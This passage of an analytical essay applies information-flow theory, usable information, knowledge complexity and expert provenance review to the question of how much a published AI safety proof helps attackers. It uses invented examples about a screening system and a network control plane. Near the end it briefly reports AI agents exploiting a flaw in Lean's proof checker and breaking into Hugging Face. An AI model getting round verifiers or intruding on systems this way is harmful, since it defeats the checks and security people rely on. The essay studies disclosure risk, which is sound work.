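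They tentatively suggest that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large. On this view, a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7. That may be right for judging how well a system keeps secrets, but it is hard to accept for a publisher adding up expected harm, because either rise adds 0.3 times the damage of a successful attack.

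### Attackers who need less than the exact answer

Few real attackers need to name one exact value at the first attempt. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, dealt with this by letting the assessor specify what the attacker wants. A gain function $g(w,x)$ gives the benefit of choosing action $w$ when the secret is $x$, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker picks the action with the highest expected gain, so the vulnerability becomes

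$$V_g(\pi)=\max_w\sum_x \pi_x\,g(w,x).$$

The assessor finds the value after the disclosure by doing the same calculation for each output and averaging the results. The original measure is the special case in which the gain is 1 for the exact answer and 0 for anything else.

In the running example, the specification cuts 64 candidates to 8. For attackers with different needs, this has the following effects:

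| What the attacker needs | Before | After | Leakage in bits | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact answer in one try | 1.6% | 12.5% | 3 | 10.9 |
| The exact answer within 8 tries | 12.5% | 100% | 3 | 87.5 |
| The exact answer within 32 tries | 50% | 100% | 1 | 50 |
| The exact answer within 64 tries | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| An answer within one step on a scale, if the 8 are neighbours | 4.7% | 37.5% | 3 | 32.8 |
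| An answer within one step on a scale, if the 8 are evenly spread | 4.7% | 12.5% | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Any workable option, if each option works for 16 of the 64 possibilities | 25% | up to 100% | up to 2 | up to 75 |

The attacker with 64 tries would have succeeded without the document, but it still saves work by cutting the average search from 32.5 tries to 4.5. If each try takes a week in the laboratory, the average saving is 28 weeks. Alvim and colleagues show that additive leakage can measure this saving, using a gain function that subtracts a point for every guess. The method can therefore also measure the part of marginal uplift that comes from saving effort.

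A disclosure can also be valuable without changing anybody's best guess. Their example is a test for a cancer that affects one person in 125. The test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people. Even after a positive result, the patient probably doesn't have cancer, so "no cancer" remains the best guess and the leakage is zero. But a doctor who cares far more about catching the rare case will act on the result. If the gain function gives the rare case enough weight to cancel its rarity, the test multiplies the expected gain by 1.83. Similarly, a one-guess measure could miss how much a document helps an attacker looking for a rare but valuable flaw in the control plane.

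Choosing a gain function therefore means judging who the attackers are. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020) note in *Posterior vulnerability and leakage*, a chapter of the textbook, that the choice may change with the adversary and with whose interests are at stake.

### What a publisher could promise

A publisher usually doesn't know what its readers already know or what they want, so it needs a limit that holds for all of them. The theory has one. For any gain function that is never negative,

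$$V_g(\pi,C)=\sum_y\max_w\sum_x \pi_x C_{x,y}\,g(w,x)\;\le\;\Bigl(\sum_y\max_x C_{x,y}\Bigr)V_g(\pi).$$

For each output $y$, the proof replaces every $C_{x,y}$ with the largest entry in that column, which can only increase the sum, and moves that entry outside. The remaining factor is the attacker's expected gain before the disclosure. The logarithm of the bracket is the channel's min-capacity, which depends on neither the prior nor the gain function. Researchers in the field call the result the "miracle" theorem (*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, 2019). *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) proves a similar bound for attackers who want to guess only some feature that depends on the secret.

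In the running example, suppose the developer might have published any of eight specifications, each leaving a different group of 128 candidates. The min-capacity is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. The developer could promise that, on average over the specifications it might have published, reading the actual one multiplies any attacker's expected gain by at most eight. Every row in both tables stays within this limit. The limit cannot be lowered because, as *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) points out, some combination of prior and gain function always reaches it.

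The promise has several weaknesses, and the most practical one is that real documents are large. If a specification contains 20 thresholds and each could take any of 1,000 values, there are $10^{60}$ possible specifications. The developer could promise only that an attacker's expected gain won't rise by more than a factor of $10^{60}$, which is too weak to be useful. The limit becomes useful when the developer publishes very little. A bare verdict of "pass" or "fail" has two possible outputs, so it can at most double anybody's expected gain. But nobody can check a bare verdict, and letting others check the claim is most of the reason for publishing a proof.

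Even doubling can matter a great deal. An attacker who is torn between two equally likely answers goes from 50% to 100% if the verdict settles the question. Alvim and colleagues derive a formula for the largest possible difference when the prior is known and no action's gain varies by more than 1:

$$\sum_y p(y)\;\tfrac12\sum_x\bigl|p(x\mid y)-\pi_x\bigr|.$$

For the specification that cuts 64 candidates to 8, the average distance between the attacker's beliefs before and after the release is 87.5 percentage points. An attacker with eight tries gains that much in chance of success. If the prior is unknown and the release involves no randomness, a release with $n$ possible documents can raise the attacker's chance of success by as much as $1-1/n$. That is 50 points for a pass-or-fail verdict and 87.5 for one of eight possible specifications. A limit on the ratio is therefore a poor guide to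 harm unless the publisher also knows roughly how likely attackers were to succeed before the release.

The requirement that gains are never negative excludes attackers who are deterred by the consequences of failure. Suppose success is worth 1 to an attacker, failure is worth −0.1, and not trying is worth 0. With 64 candidates left, an attempt has an expected value of about −0.08, so the attacker does nothing. With 8 left, the expected value is about +0.04, so the attacker goes ahead. The attacker's expected gain rises from zero to about 0.04, an increase that no finite factor can describe. The chance of harm from this attacker rises from zero to 12.5%.

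The promise is also an average over the documents that the developer might have published, but the developer has only one to publish. Suppose the literature's 64 candidates are divided unevenly among the eight possible specifications, with 57 in one group and one in each of the other seven. The average chance of a correct guess is still 1/8 and the average leakage is still 3 bits. But seven times in 64, the specification will leave a single candidate and so reveal the answer. The rest of the time, it will leave 57 and reveal almost nothing. The developer can see which case it is in, so it should calculate the figure for the document it plans to publish.

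Differential privacy, a method for protecting people whose details are in a dataset, uses a worst-case standard instead. The talk abstract *Quantitative Information Flow Refinement Orders and Application to Differential Privacy* explains that a possible attack counts against a system however unlikely it is. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) distinguishes a capacity that limits only average leakage from a stricter one that also limits the worst case. The stricter one is of little use for most specifications, because a specification is meant to rule things out, and completely ruling out a possibility that some attacker thought almost certain can improve that attacker's position by an unlimited factor.

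### Why documents can't be cleared one at a time

Two documents that each leak nothing about a secret can together leak all of it. Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 63, with all values equally likely. A developer picks a second number, the mask, at random from the same range and adds it to the secret, subtracting 64 if the total is 64 or more. If the secret is 23 and the mask is 50, the masked value is 9.

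Someone who sees only the 9 or only the mask still has a 1/64 chance of guessing the secret. Every secret from 0 to 63 could have produced the 9 with an equally likely mask, and the developer chose the mask at random. Anyone with both numbers can subtract one from the other and recover the 23. The leakage is therefore 0 bits for each document alone and 6 bits for the pair.

Ordinary publishing can have an effect similar to publishing a secret and its mask, which nobody is likely to do deliberately. An auditor might list the weak components of a network product by reference number, and the manufacturer might later publish a parts catalogue that explains the numbers. The catalogue would look harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the audit. This is worse than the gradual drift described earlier, which a running total would have revealed, because here the total stays at zero until the last document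 comes out.

If the assessor treats every earlier release as part of the literature, the second document will show its full 6 bits and fail the test. This works only if the assessor knows about the first document, which by then is already public. It also blames only the party that publishes second, which may have done nothing unusual.

Capacity gives an earlier warning because it counts everything a document reveals, including facts that may matter only later. The mask has 64 possible values, so a channel that reveals it has a capacity of 6 bits even though it leaks nothing about the secret on its own. If two documents involve no further randomness, the number of possible pairs is at most the number of possibilities for the first times the number for the second, so the sum of their capacities is a safe upper limit for the pair. That total soon becomes as useless as the $10^{60}$ above. *On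 the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives separate theorems for systems whose parts share an input, as two documents about the same facts do.

### Leakage about related facts

A document can also help someone learn about a subject that it never mentions. In the 1970s, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful database can meet this standard. Alvim and colleagues repeat her example of an observer who knows only that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. If a statistical office publishes the average height of Lithuanian women, the observer learns Turing's height, even though Turing isn't in the data.

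Safety documents could leak in the same way. Suppose a developer's specification reveals which of eight equally likely weaknesses its control plane has to guard against. A rival product shares some of the code, so there is a 50% chance that it has the same weakness, and otherwise it has one of the other seven. The release raises an attacker's chance of guessing the rival's weakness from one in eight to one in two. The specification has therefore leaked 2 bits about another company's product, and that company had no say in the release.

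Whatever the relationship between the two secrets, a document can't leak more bits about the second secret than the document's capacity, which is 3 bits here. If the products were certain to share the weakness, the leakage would reach that limit. Bordenabe and Smith prove in *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow* that allowing for every possible correlation is equivalent to allowing for every possible gain function, so one limit can serve for both.

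The limit is especially useful because it also holds for relationships that nobody has discovered yet. Alvim and colleagues give the example of someone's favourite dish, which may be harmless to reveal now but less so if medical researchers later link diet to a disease. Similarly, the screening system's developers can't foresee what biologists will learn about related molecules over the next ten years, and they can't withdraw a world model that people have already downloaded. But the limit only helps if the capacity is small, and a precise world model would have an enormous capacity.

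### Exact and coarse boundaries

One way to publish less is to specify the boundary between safe and harmful coarsely. Suppose the boundary lies at one of 1,024 equally likely points on a scale, and everything above it is harmful. An exact specification leaks all 10 bits, while one that reveals only which of eight equal bands contains the boundary leaks 3 bits and leaves the attacker with 128 possibilities.

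The coarse version can never be more useful to an attacker than the exact one, because rounding processes the exact release without looking at the secret again. A release produced this way leaks no more than the original for any prior or gain function. Alvim and colleagues cite a proof of the converse, that a release which leaks no more than another for every prior and gain function must be equivalent to a processed version of it. The same theorem applies to auditors, since their aims can also be expressed as a gain function. Coarsening can't help them either, so the developer has to judge whether it reduces the release's usefulness more for attackers than for auditors.

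Sometimes an auditor loses very little. If the system rejects everything from the bottom of the published band upwards, an auditor who accepts the band can confirm that nothing harmful gets through. Legitimate customers are worse off, because the system also refuses about 64 harmless points on average, or 6% of the scale.

The developer has to enforce the coarse boundary as well as publish it, because an attacker can find an exact boundary by submitting orders. Each acceptance or refusal halves the remaining range, so seven orders are enough to search 128 possibilities. Revisions can also weaken the protection. If a second edition uses bands of the same width but shifts their edges by half a band, a reader with both editions can narrow the boundary to 64 points.

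A coarse boundary protects only against attackers who need to know precisely where harm begins. An attacker who would settle for anything harmful can choose a point near the top of the scale, and the coarse specification shows where that is as well as the exact one would. Coarse boundaries also work better for the screening system than for the control plane, whose rules are mostly yes-or-no. For example, a specification that only roughly restricts a network to authorised devices guarantees little.

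### Limits of the method for safety proofs

Every uplift calculation above needed a prior, and nobody knows what it should be. The capacity limit avoids this problem for ratios but not for differences, which determine the harm. There may also be no single correct prior, because each reader knows a different part of the literature.

Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argue in *Belief in Information Flow* that a measure based only on uncertainty fails when attackers hold mistaken beliefs. Suppose an attacker is 99% sure of the wrong design and gives the right one a 1% chance. If a document moves both figures to 50%, the attacker becomes less certain but much closer to the truth. A published account of a failed design could easily have this effect on someone who was pursuing that design.

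It is also unclear what counts as the secret. The textbook chapter *Modeling secrets*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020), begins with clear cases such as a password or a person's location. A biological hazard is more like a long project that requires many things besides the right design. If an attacker who knows the right design still has only a 1% chance of making it work, the running example's gain of 10.9 percentage points shrinks to about 0.1. The leakage is 3 bits either way, so a figure in bits would not reflect the protection that tacit knowledge provides.

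The method can also understate how much a document helps an attacker, because it assumes the attacker already has the list of candidates and only needs to choose among them. For many readers of the control plane's assumption list, the valuable part would be the list itself, and the theory has no natural way to represent a possibility the attacker had never considered.

Quantitative information flow assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who draws every conclusion the evidence supports. If a proof follows entirely from published facts, this observer could already have derived it, so publishing it leaks zero bits, even if a real attacker would have needed years to find it.

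## Why a proof derived from public facts can still help

A proof derived from public facts adds zero bits of information only for a reader who already sees every consequence of those facts. No real reader does, including anyone who might misuse the proof. Philosophers encountered this problem long before computer scientists did, because the standard theory of information implies that nobody learns anything from logic.

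### The scandal of deduction

D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, trace the difficulty to the principle that the less probable a statement is, the more information it carries. In bits, a statement $P$ carries $-\log_2 \Pr(P)$, so a statement that is true in every possible case has probability 1 and carries 0 bits. Whenever a conclusion follows from some premises, the statement "if the premises hold, the conclusion holds" is true in every possible case, so the step from premises to conclusion adds 0 bits. By this measure, a mathematics textbook contains no information beyond its axioms. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction" in 1973, since there would be little point in logic or mathematics if it were true.

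One old reply is that a theorem can be psychologically new to us even though it adds nothing to the axioms, which may be right but gives an assessor nothing to measure. Hintikka instead distinguished depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which it can increase. On his account, though, deductions that use only "and", "or" and "not" are still uninformative, because every question in that logic can be settled mechanically by checking each combination of true and false.

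D'Agostino and Floridi reply that this procedure is useless in practice. Each extra basic statement doubles the number of rows, so 100 statements need about $10^{30}$ rows. No known method is fast on all such problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If a reader can't feasibly extract a conclusion from the premises, it makes little sense to say the reader already has it.

D'Agostino and Floridi also explain why some deductions are harder than others. Suppose the control plane admits devices through either an office network or a relay, and checks the device's key in both cases. To conclude that it always checks the key, a reader has to assume that a device came through the office, work out what follows, and then do the same assuming that it didn't. Neither assumption is among the premises. D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary additions virtual information, and they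 rank deductions by how deeply a reader must nest them. There is a feasible method for any fixed depth, but it takes more computation as the depth increases.

A reader of a released proof can see which suppositions to make and doesn't have to try the ones that lead nowhere. Depth is only a rough guide to how much this helps, because the theory covers simple logic, while a proof about biology would also involve probabilities and chemistry. Plenty of long proofs are shallow, too.

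### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the reader's limits into the measure itself. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods that a reader can carry out. The reader's uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the average surprise under the best of these methods:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[x](y)\bigr].$$

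The usable information in $X$ is how much seeing $X$ reduces this uncertainty, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

The main example in "A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints" is an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's sense, the coded text can contain everything about the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode it. An ordinary reader learns almost nothing from it until somebody decodes it. Under Shannon's measure, processing data can't increase the information it contains about something else. Processing can increase usable information, however, because it may put the data into a form that the reader's methods can handle. Turning forty papers into one proof could increase usable information in the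 same way.

To measure a document against the literature $L$, an assessor needs what the document adds beyond $L$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version that fits:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(d\to Y\mid L)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid L)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid L,d).$$

Take 64 equally likely candidates, and suppose that the public papers together identify the right one, but only after years of work. A developer publishes a derivation that narrows the 64 to 8. With these invented figures, the document adds the following:

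| Reader | Uncertainty with the literature | Uncertainty with the document too | Usable information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who cannot follow the derivation | 6 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits |
| Skilled group that can follow it but not find it | 6 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Expert group that had already got this far | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Reader with unlimited computing power | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

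People in the middle of the skill range gain most, as Shevlane and Dafoe expected. Better tools reduce the uncertainty in both columns, so they can raise or lower the last column, as with the novices' AI tutor.

Xu and colleagues also show how to estimate usable information from samples, with an error that shrinks as the number of samples grows. But the assessor needs many similar questions with known answers. If there is only one fixed secret, $\mathcal{V}$ may include the method "always name the right answer", and under the measure the reader then counts as already knowing the secret. A related criticism is that $\mathcal{V}$ limits the time a reader spends using a method but not the time spent finding it. Much of a proof's value is that it spares the reader this search, so the measure can leave out much of the help.

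### Knowledge in a proof

Cryptographers approached the same problem by asking what a reader can do after seeing a proof that they couldn't do before. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, note that a proof usually reveals more than the truth of its theorem. For example, the obvious way to prove that a road network has a round trip visiting every town exactly once is to show the trip, which also tells the checker the route. The paper defines a proof as zero-knowledge if the checker sees nothing they couldn't have computed efficiently themselves, given that the theorem is true.

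*Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (Goldreich and Petrank, 1997) uses two messages to show how much knowledge differs from information in Shannon's sense. If Alice sends Bob $n$ random bits, he receives $n$ bits of information but no knowledge, because he could have tossed coins himself. If she sends him the prime factors of a large number he already has, he receives no information, because the number determines its factors. But he gains a great deal of knowledge, assuming that factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe. Similarly, a proof derived from public facts adds no information to those facts, but it can give readers knowledge that would have been hard to work out themselves.

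Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much a proof adds to what is already public. The most intuitive is to replace the proof with a helper who answers yes-or-no questions, and count the answers, each worth one bit, that a reader needs to do efficiently whatever the proof made possible. A 10,000-line proof might score only a few hundred bits if a reader can rebuild the rest from one clever idea. Cutting the proof to a one-page sketch would then protect nothing if the sketch still contained that idea.

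The measure is too coarse for judging how much a release adds to what is already public, because it gives no weight to anything a reader can compute in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but the work can still take years. A document could therefore score zero even if it saved an attacker millions of dollars.

In theory, a developer can prove a statement without revealing the steps. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every statement with a short checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the statement is true. Sometimes that is the information the reader finds useful.

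### Epiplexity

The newest of the three measures tries to separate the patterns in data from the noise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, imagine a limited observer compressing a dataset $X$ into two parts: a program $P$ that describes the patterns, and the leftover bits that the program can't predict. Among programs that run within a time limit $T$, they choose the one that minimises the total,

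$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\Bigl\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 1/P(X)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The length of that program, $|P^{*}|$, is the epiplexity, and the rest of the description length is the time-bounded entropy. A file of random passwords has high entropy and almost no epiplexity.

In one experiment, researchers trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update by a fixed rule. For each of three rules, a model had to predict the row after 48 steps from the first row. The first rule's output was easy to predict, and the second produced output that the model could not distinguish from random noise. With the third, the model slowly learned a rich set of patterns. The rules were almost equally simple and took the same amount of computing to run, so the effort behind a document is a poor guide to how much a reader can learn from it. The order of the material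 also matters. Models trained on chess games learned more structure when the final position came before the moves, and they were later better at judging who was winning.

The epiplexity of a released proof would measure how much reusable method a reader could take from it. It also bears on what counts as already public. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse for a learner who has the simulator's code, because little is left to discover. But Finzi and colleagues found that a model without enough computing power to simulate an automaton step by step had to learn shortcuts instead. Similarly, readers who have a world model's code but not the computing power to run it would still gain from its outputs, so making the model public doesn't necessarily make those outputs harmless.

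Epiplexity is not yet a practical test. Estimating it involves training neural networks, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the estimators offer no low-compute way to measure a single batch of data, let alone one proof. Epiplexity also does not measure what the structure is about, so a proof about bridges and a proof about toxins could have the same score. Finzi and colleagues stress that the patterns a model learns may be irrelevant to any particular task.

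Computation does not, however, create facts about the world. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that Shannon's rule still holds for any closed process that only reworks its own data, and that further gains need an outside signal, such as an experiment. If the developers of the screening system worked only from published papers, their document helps only by saving work.

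### The price of a search

The work a document saves an attacker is easier to express in money than in bits. Suppose that exactly one of a million candidates works and each test costs $10. An attacker who tests them in random order will need about half a million tests on average, which would cost $5 million. A document that narrows the list to 100 candidates cuts the average cost to about $500.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) connects the two ways of counting. It shows that, for an idealised problem-solver, the logarithm of the greatest speed-up some data can give equals the information the data share with the solution. Cutting a million candidates to 100 is a 10,000-fold speed-up, or about 13.3 bits.

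Now let AI bring the price of a test down to one cent. The document still gives the same 13.3 bits, but the search without it costs only $5,000, so that is roughly all it can save. The table adds invented budgets for 1,000 groups that might want to do the search:

| Price of a test | Average cost without the document | Average cost with it | Groups able to pay without it | Groups able to pay with it |
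|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5,000,000 | $500 | 5 | 950 |
| 1 cent | $5,000 | 50 cents | 900 | 1,000 |

The document's marginal uplift falls from 945 extra groups to 100. Meanwhile, the world has become far more dangerous, because 900 groups can now manage without any document. A developer who reported only the falling uplift would describe the document accurately but mislead readers about the danger.

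The price of a test will fall more for some systems than for others. For the control plane, a test means running a program, so cheaper computing and better AI reduce its price directly. For the screening system, a computer can rank the candidates, but an attacker may still need a laboratory to find out which of them works. The world model matters most here because it might replace the laboratory test. If it turned a $10 experiment into a reliable one-cent calculation, it would save an attacker $4,995,000, even without ruling out any candidates. The concern that someone could reverse a model's purpose is plausible, because researchers have already used a model built to avoid toxicity to design toxic molecules.

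### Finding, checking and knowing that an answer exists

Goldwasser and colleagues require that a checker can verify a proof efficiently, however long the prover took to find it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, explain why proofs about software can be easier to check than to find. Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step the program can take, and rules out a violation. For the control plane, the invariant might be that every device on the list of reachable devices has a current authorisation. An invariant can be checked by looking at single states and single steps, but finding one is an open-ended search with no general rule for when to give up.

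An attacker who keeps failing can't tell whether no answer exists or the next attempt would find it. Hearing that somebody has succeeded removes this doubt, even if they reveal nothing about how. In the earlier example of a million candidates at $10 a test, suppose that success is worth $8 million to an attacker who thinks there is only a 20% chance that any candidate works. A full search would cost $5 million on average if one works and $10 million if none does. The expected cost is $9 million for an expected reward of $1.6 million, so the attacker doesn't start. If the attacker then learns that one of the candidates does work, the expected cost falls to $5 million and the expected reward rises to $8 million. The search is now worthwhile, even though there are still a million candidates to search.

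As Blum (1986) points out in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, a zero-knowledge proof shows that the prover knows a proof, so it doesn't hide the fact that one exists. That was Blum's purpose, and it suits a mathematician who wants credit before publishing, but it suits a developer less well if attackers want to know whether the result exists.

Readers of a safety proof normally learn that a safe design exists, which mostly attracts other developers. But if the specification very carefully excludes a kind of harm that most people thought impossible, an attacker may infer that the developers had a reason to exclude it. The proof can also discourage attackers from searching the proven part for flaws. They may then target the assumptions instead, which may be an improvement if the developer has guarded those well.

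### Help with the safe design and help with the harm

An assessor should estimate separately how much work a proof saves a developer building the safe system and how much it saves an attacker trying to cause the harm. The control plane's proof might save a rival developer 20 person-years and an attacker two days (both figures are invented). Adding the two figures together would make the proof look dangerous, even though almost all of the saved work is the developer's.

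A proof can help defenders more than attackers because the two need different kinds of evidence. Kang and Kim point out that safety is a claim about every possible input, while an attacker needs only one input that works. A correct proof that no such input exists within the world model doesn't contain one, so it can help an attacker only indirectly, for instance by naming an invariant that a hardware fault might break.

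The screening system is different because both sides can use its world model's predictions, so it may save them similar amounts of work. Even a bare list of approved designs can help attackers if nearly everything is on it. If a developer certifies 990 designs out of 1,000, any harmful ones must be among the other ten. Some of those ten may still be safe, because a cautious system rejects what it can't prove safe, and Kang and Kim note that some safe programs have no proof. An attacker would learn almost nothing if the developer certified only ten designs out of a million.

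Usable information is the best of the three measures for keeping these apart, because the assessor has to specify $Y$. The assessor can calculate it once with $Y$ as the safe design and once with $Y$ as the harm.

### What cheap derivation does to the baseline

*Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) treats seeing every consequence as an ideal that real reasoners can approach as their computing resources grow. AI is moving readers closer to that ideal, at least in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published a catalogue of proofs by an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. Kang and Kim cite press reports of 722 manuscripts in 372 families, many with Lean versions that a program can check. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might have faults. AI systems have also found errors in Lean's checker. One of OpenAI's agents found two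 ways to prove a falsehood by exploiting a flaw in Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid.

The catalogue is better evidence of scale than of price, since Kang and Kim report no cost per proof. It is also a collection of mathematics, and verifying a real system involves much more than that. But the catalogue and the benchmark results that ARIA cites for verified programs together suggest that the steps of a proof are becoming much cheaper to reproduce. An attacker who can regenerate those steps from the specification gains little when a developer publishes them.

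The ease of this kind of search also helps attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face by a process that Kang and Kim consider essentially the same as the search for proofs: a model proposes candidates, a mechanical test accepts or rejects each one, and the successes are kept. Even without the published list, an attacker could use this process to look for ways to break the control plane's assumptions, but the list would show them where to start.

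Combining a scattered scientific literature is harder to automate reliably, because no program can confirm the result. Kang and Kim make the general point that a mechanical check can show that a conclusion follows from the recorded data, but not that the data represent the world correctly. An AI system might produce a plausible synthesis of toxicology for a few dollars, but a reader without expertise or a laboratory couldn't tell whether to trust it. There seem to be no public figures for the cost of a *correct* synthesis. Until there are, it would be unwise to assume that the baseline for the screening system's world model has risen as fast as the one for proof steps.

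A developer could measure part of what a proof document adds before publishing it, by giving AI agents only the public sources and recording what they derive and how much work it takes. The wording of the task matters a great deal, because an agent given the exact theorem to prove already has the specification and a strong hint that a proof exists. The work it does therefore measures only how much the proof's steps add. Running a second set of agents with only the general topic would show how much the specification adds.

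If the agents succeed in such a trial, the resources they used are an upper limit on what the work requires without the document. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the agents may have stopped just short of an answer that an attacker with a larger budget or next year's model would reach.

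## Expert readers comparing a document with public sources

Trials with AI agents can show how hard a proof is to reproduce, but a developer has to ask experts in the field whether a synthesis of toxicology is right or would help somebody do harm. Editors and officials have mostly relied on such expert reading when deciding what to publish. It is cheap and quick, but it goes wrong in some predictable ways.

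### A reading procedure

The readers start by splitting the document into claims, each small enough to have its own source. Parts of the document other than sentences can also be claims. A parameter in the world model is a claim about the world, and a list of forty references amounts to a claim that those are the papers that matter.

The expert readers then build a provenance table that lists each claim, its nearest public source, and the skill and time needed to find that source. The time is the hardest part to fill in, because a reader who has the document can search for the exact claim and may find it in twenty minutes, while an attacker without the document wouldn't know what to search for. The developer should therefore also give the search to somebody who knows only the general topic and record both times, since the difference between them is a large part of what the document adds.

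Next, several readers take the roles of actors with different levels of skill, such as a newcomer, a recent graduate and a specialist. Each reader works alone and writes down how likely their actor would be to succeed with public sources only, and then with the document as well. They discuss their estimates only afterwards, because otherwise the most senior or confident person tends to determine everyone's estimate.

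Finally, the readers review combinations. Forty claims form 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, too many to examine one by one. It is easier to start from the harm, list in general terms the steps an attacker would have to complete, and mark which claims help with each. This can reveal a step that three claims together nearly complete, although each helps little alone. The readers should include earlier releases, since a new document may supply the missing part of an old one.

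Four rows for the hypothetical screening system might look like this, with invented entries:

| Claim | Nearest public source | Skill and time without the document | What the document adds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen compares each order with a list of controlled sequences. | Published screening guidance | Anyone, one hour | Almost nothing | Publish |
| Comparing predicted structures catches some harmful sequences that a plain comparison misses. | Review articles | Biology graduate, one week | Evidence that the method is reliable enough for a proof | Publish |
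| Harm begins at a stated point on the model's scale. | Measurements in 30 papers, some of which conflict | Specialist, six months | A choice of which measurements to trust | Publish a coarse band and show auditors the exact point |
| An early version of the screen accepted a harmful example. | None | Specialist with a laboratory, a year or more | A new fact | Withhold |

A developer who checked only whether each claim had a public source would have withheld the harmful example and published the exact threshold. Every measurement behind the threshold is in print, but the document would still save a specialist six months. The review of combinations also matters, because the claim about predicted structures is harmless alone but could help an attacker build a private copy of the screen if published with the exact threshold.

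### RAND's survey of public maps

The best model for a provenance table comes from a survey of geographic data. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies hurriedly removed maps and databases from their websites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency then asked RAND how much such data could help a terrorist. RAND's report, *Mapping the Risks* (2004), proposes that officials screen information by asking, in order, whether it is useful for choosing a target or planning an attack, whether it is unique or available elsewhere, and whether the security gained by restricting it would justify what society would lose.

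One group of analysts studied what attackers need by working through hypothetical attacks on many kinds of site. Another group searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices that published geographic data. From these, they picked 629 datasets that seemed especially likely to contain sensitive information. They also searched more than 2,000 non-federal websites for alternative sources.

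| Judgement | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant to the map specialists at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful, according to the specialists in targeting | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Critical, meaning that an attack would be impossible without it | 0 | 0% |

The fall from 493 to 36 is the most useful result for proof reviewers. The data hadn't changed, but the new readers knew what attackers would want and how else they could get it. Many attackers, for example, could visit the site. A developer's own biologists might similarly flag far too much if nobody on the panel understood how attackers work.

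RAND also found 39 datasets that agencies had withdrawn since the attacks. It ranked only four as significant enough to deserve a closer look, so most of the hurried removals probably did little to improve security. Of the datasets with at least some significance, about 40% were tools that combined information so users could compare sites, and a world model is more like these tools than like a map.

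Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) explain in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, a summary of the study, that information for choosing and locating a target is abundant, while the details for planning an attack are scarce. A safety proof probably has a similar division, since it is usually easy to learn that a class of molecules is dangerous but much harder to learn exactly where the danger begins.

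The percentages describe only the 629 datasets, which the analysts chose because they looked sensitive. But RAND's press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), applied the figure of less than 1% to federal websites and databases in general. The share among all federal datasets could well be lower, though the analysts could have missed sensitive data that didn't look sensitive. Even if the 629 had been a random sample, finding no critical datasets among them would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

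The analysts agreed on the rankings in group discussions, so the study doesn't show how often they would have disagreed working alone. When in doubt, they ranked a dataset as more useful, which makes the low totals more convincing. But they couldn't open two of the four most significant datasets, which were password-protected. The most important limitation for a safety proof is that the study left out new information that somebody might create by combining sources.

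Shapiro and Siegel found the third filter too vague, and RAND acknowledged that nobody had done a comprehensive study of the value of public access to the data. A proof's developer could partly fill this gap by adding a column to the provenance table for what an auditor would lose if each claim were removed. For each claim, the readers would ask which part of the guarantee outsiders could no longer check without it, and whether showing the claim to a few auditors would be enough. Both questions have fairly definite answers. In the example above, removing the description of the screen would make an audit almost impossible, but removing the harmful example would hinder it little if the developer had fixed the fault.

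### Why "it is public somewhere" is a weak finding

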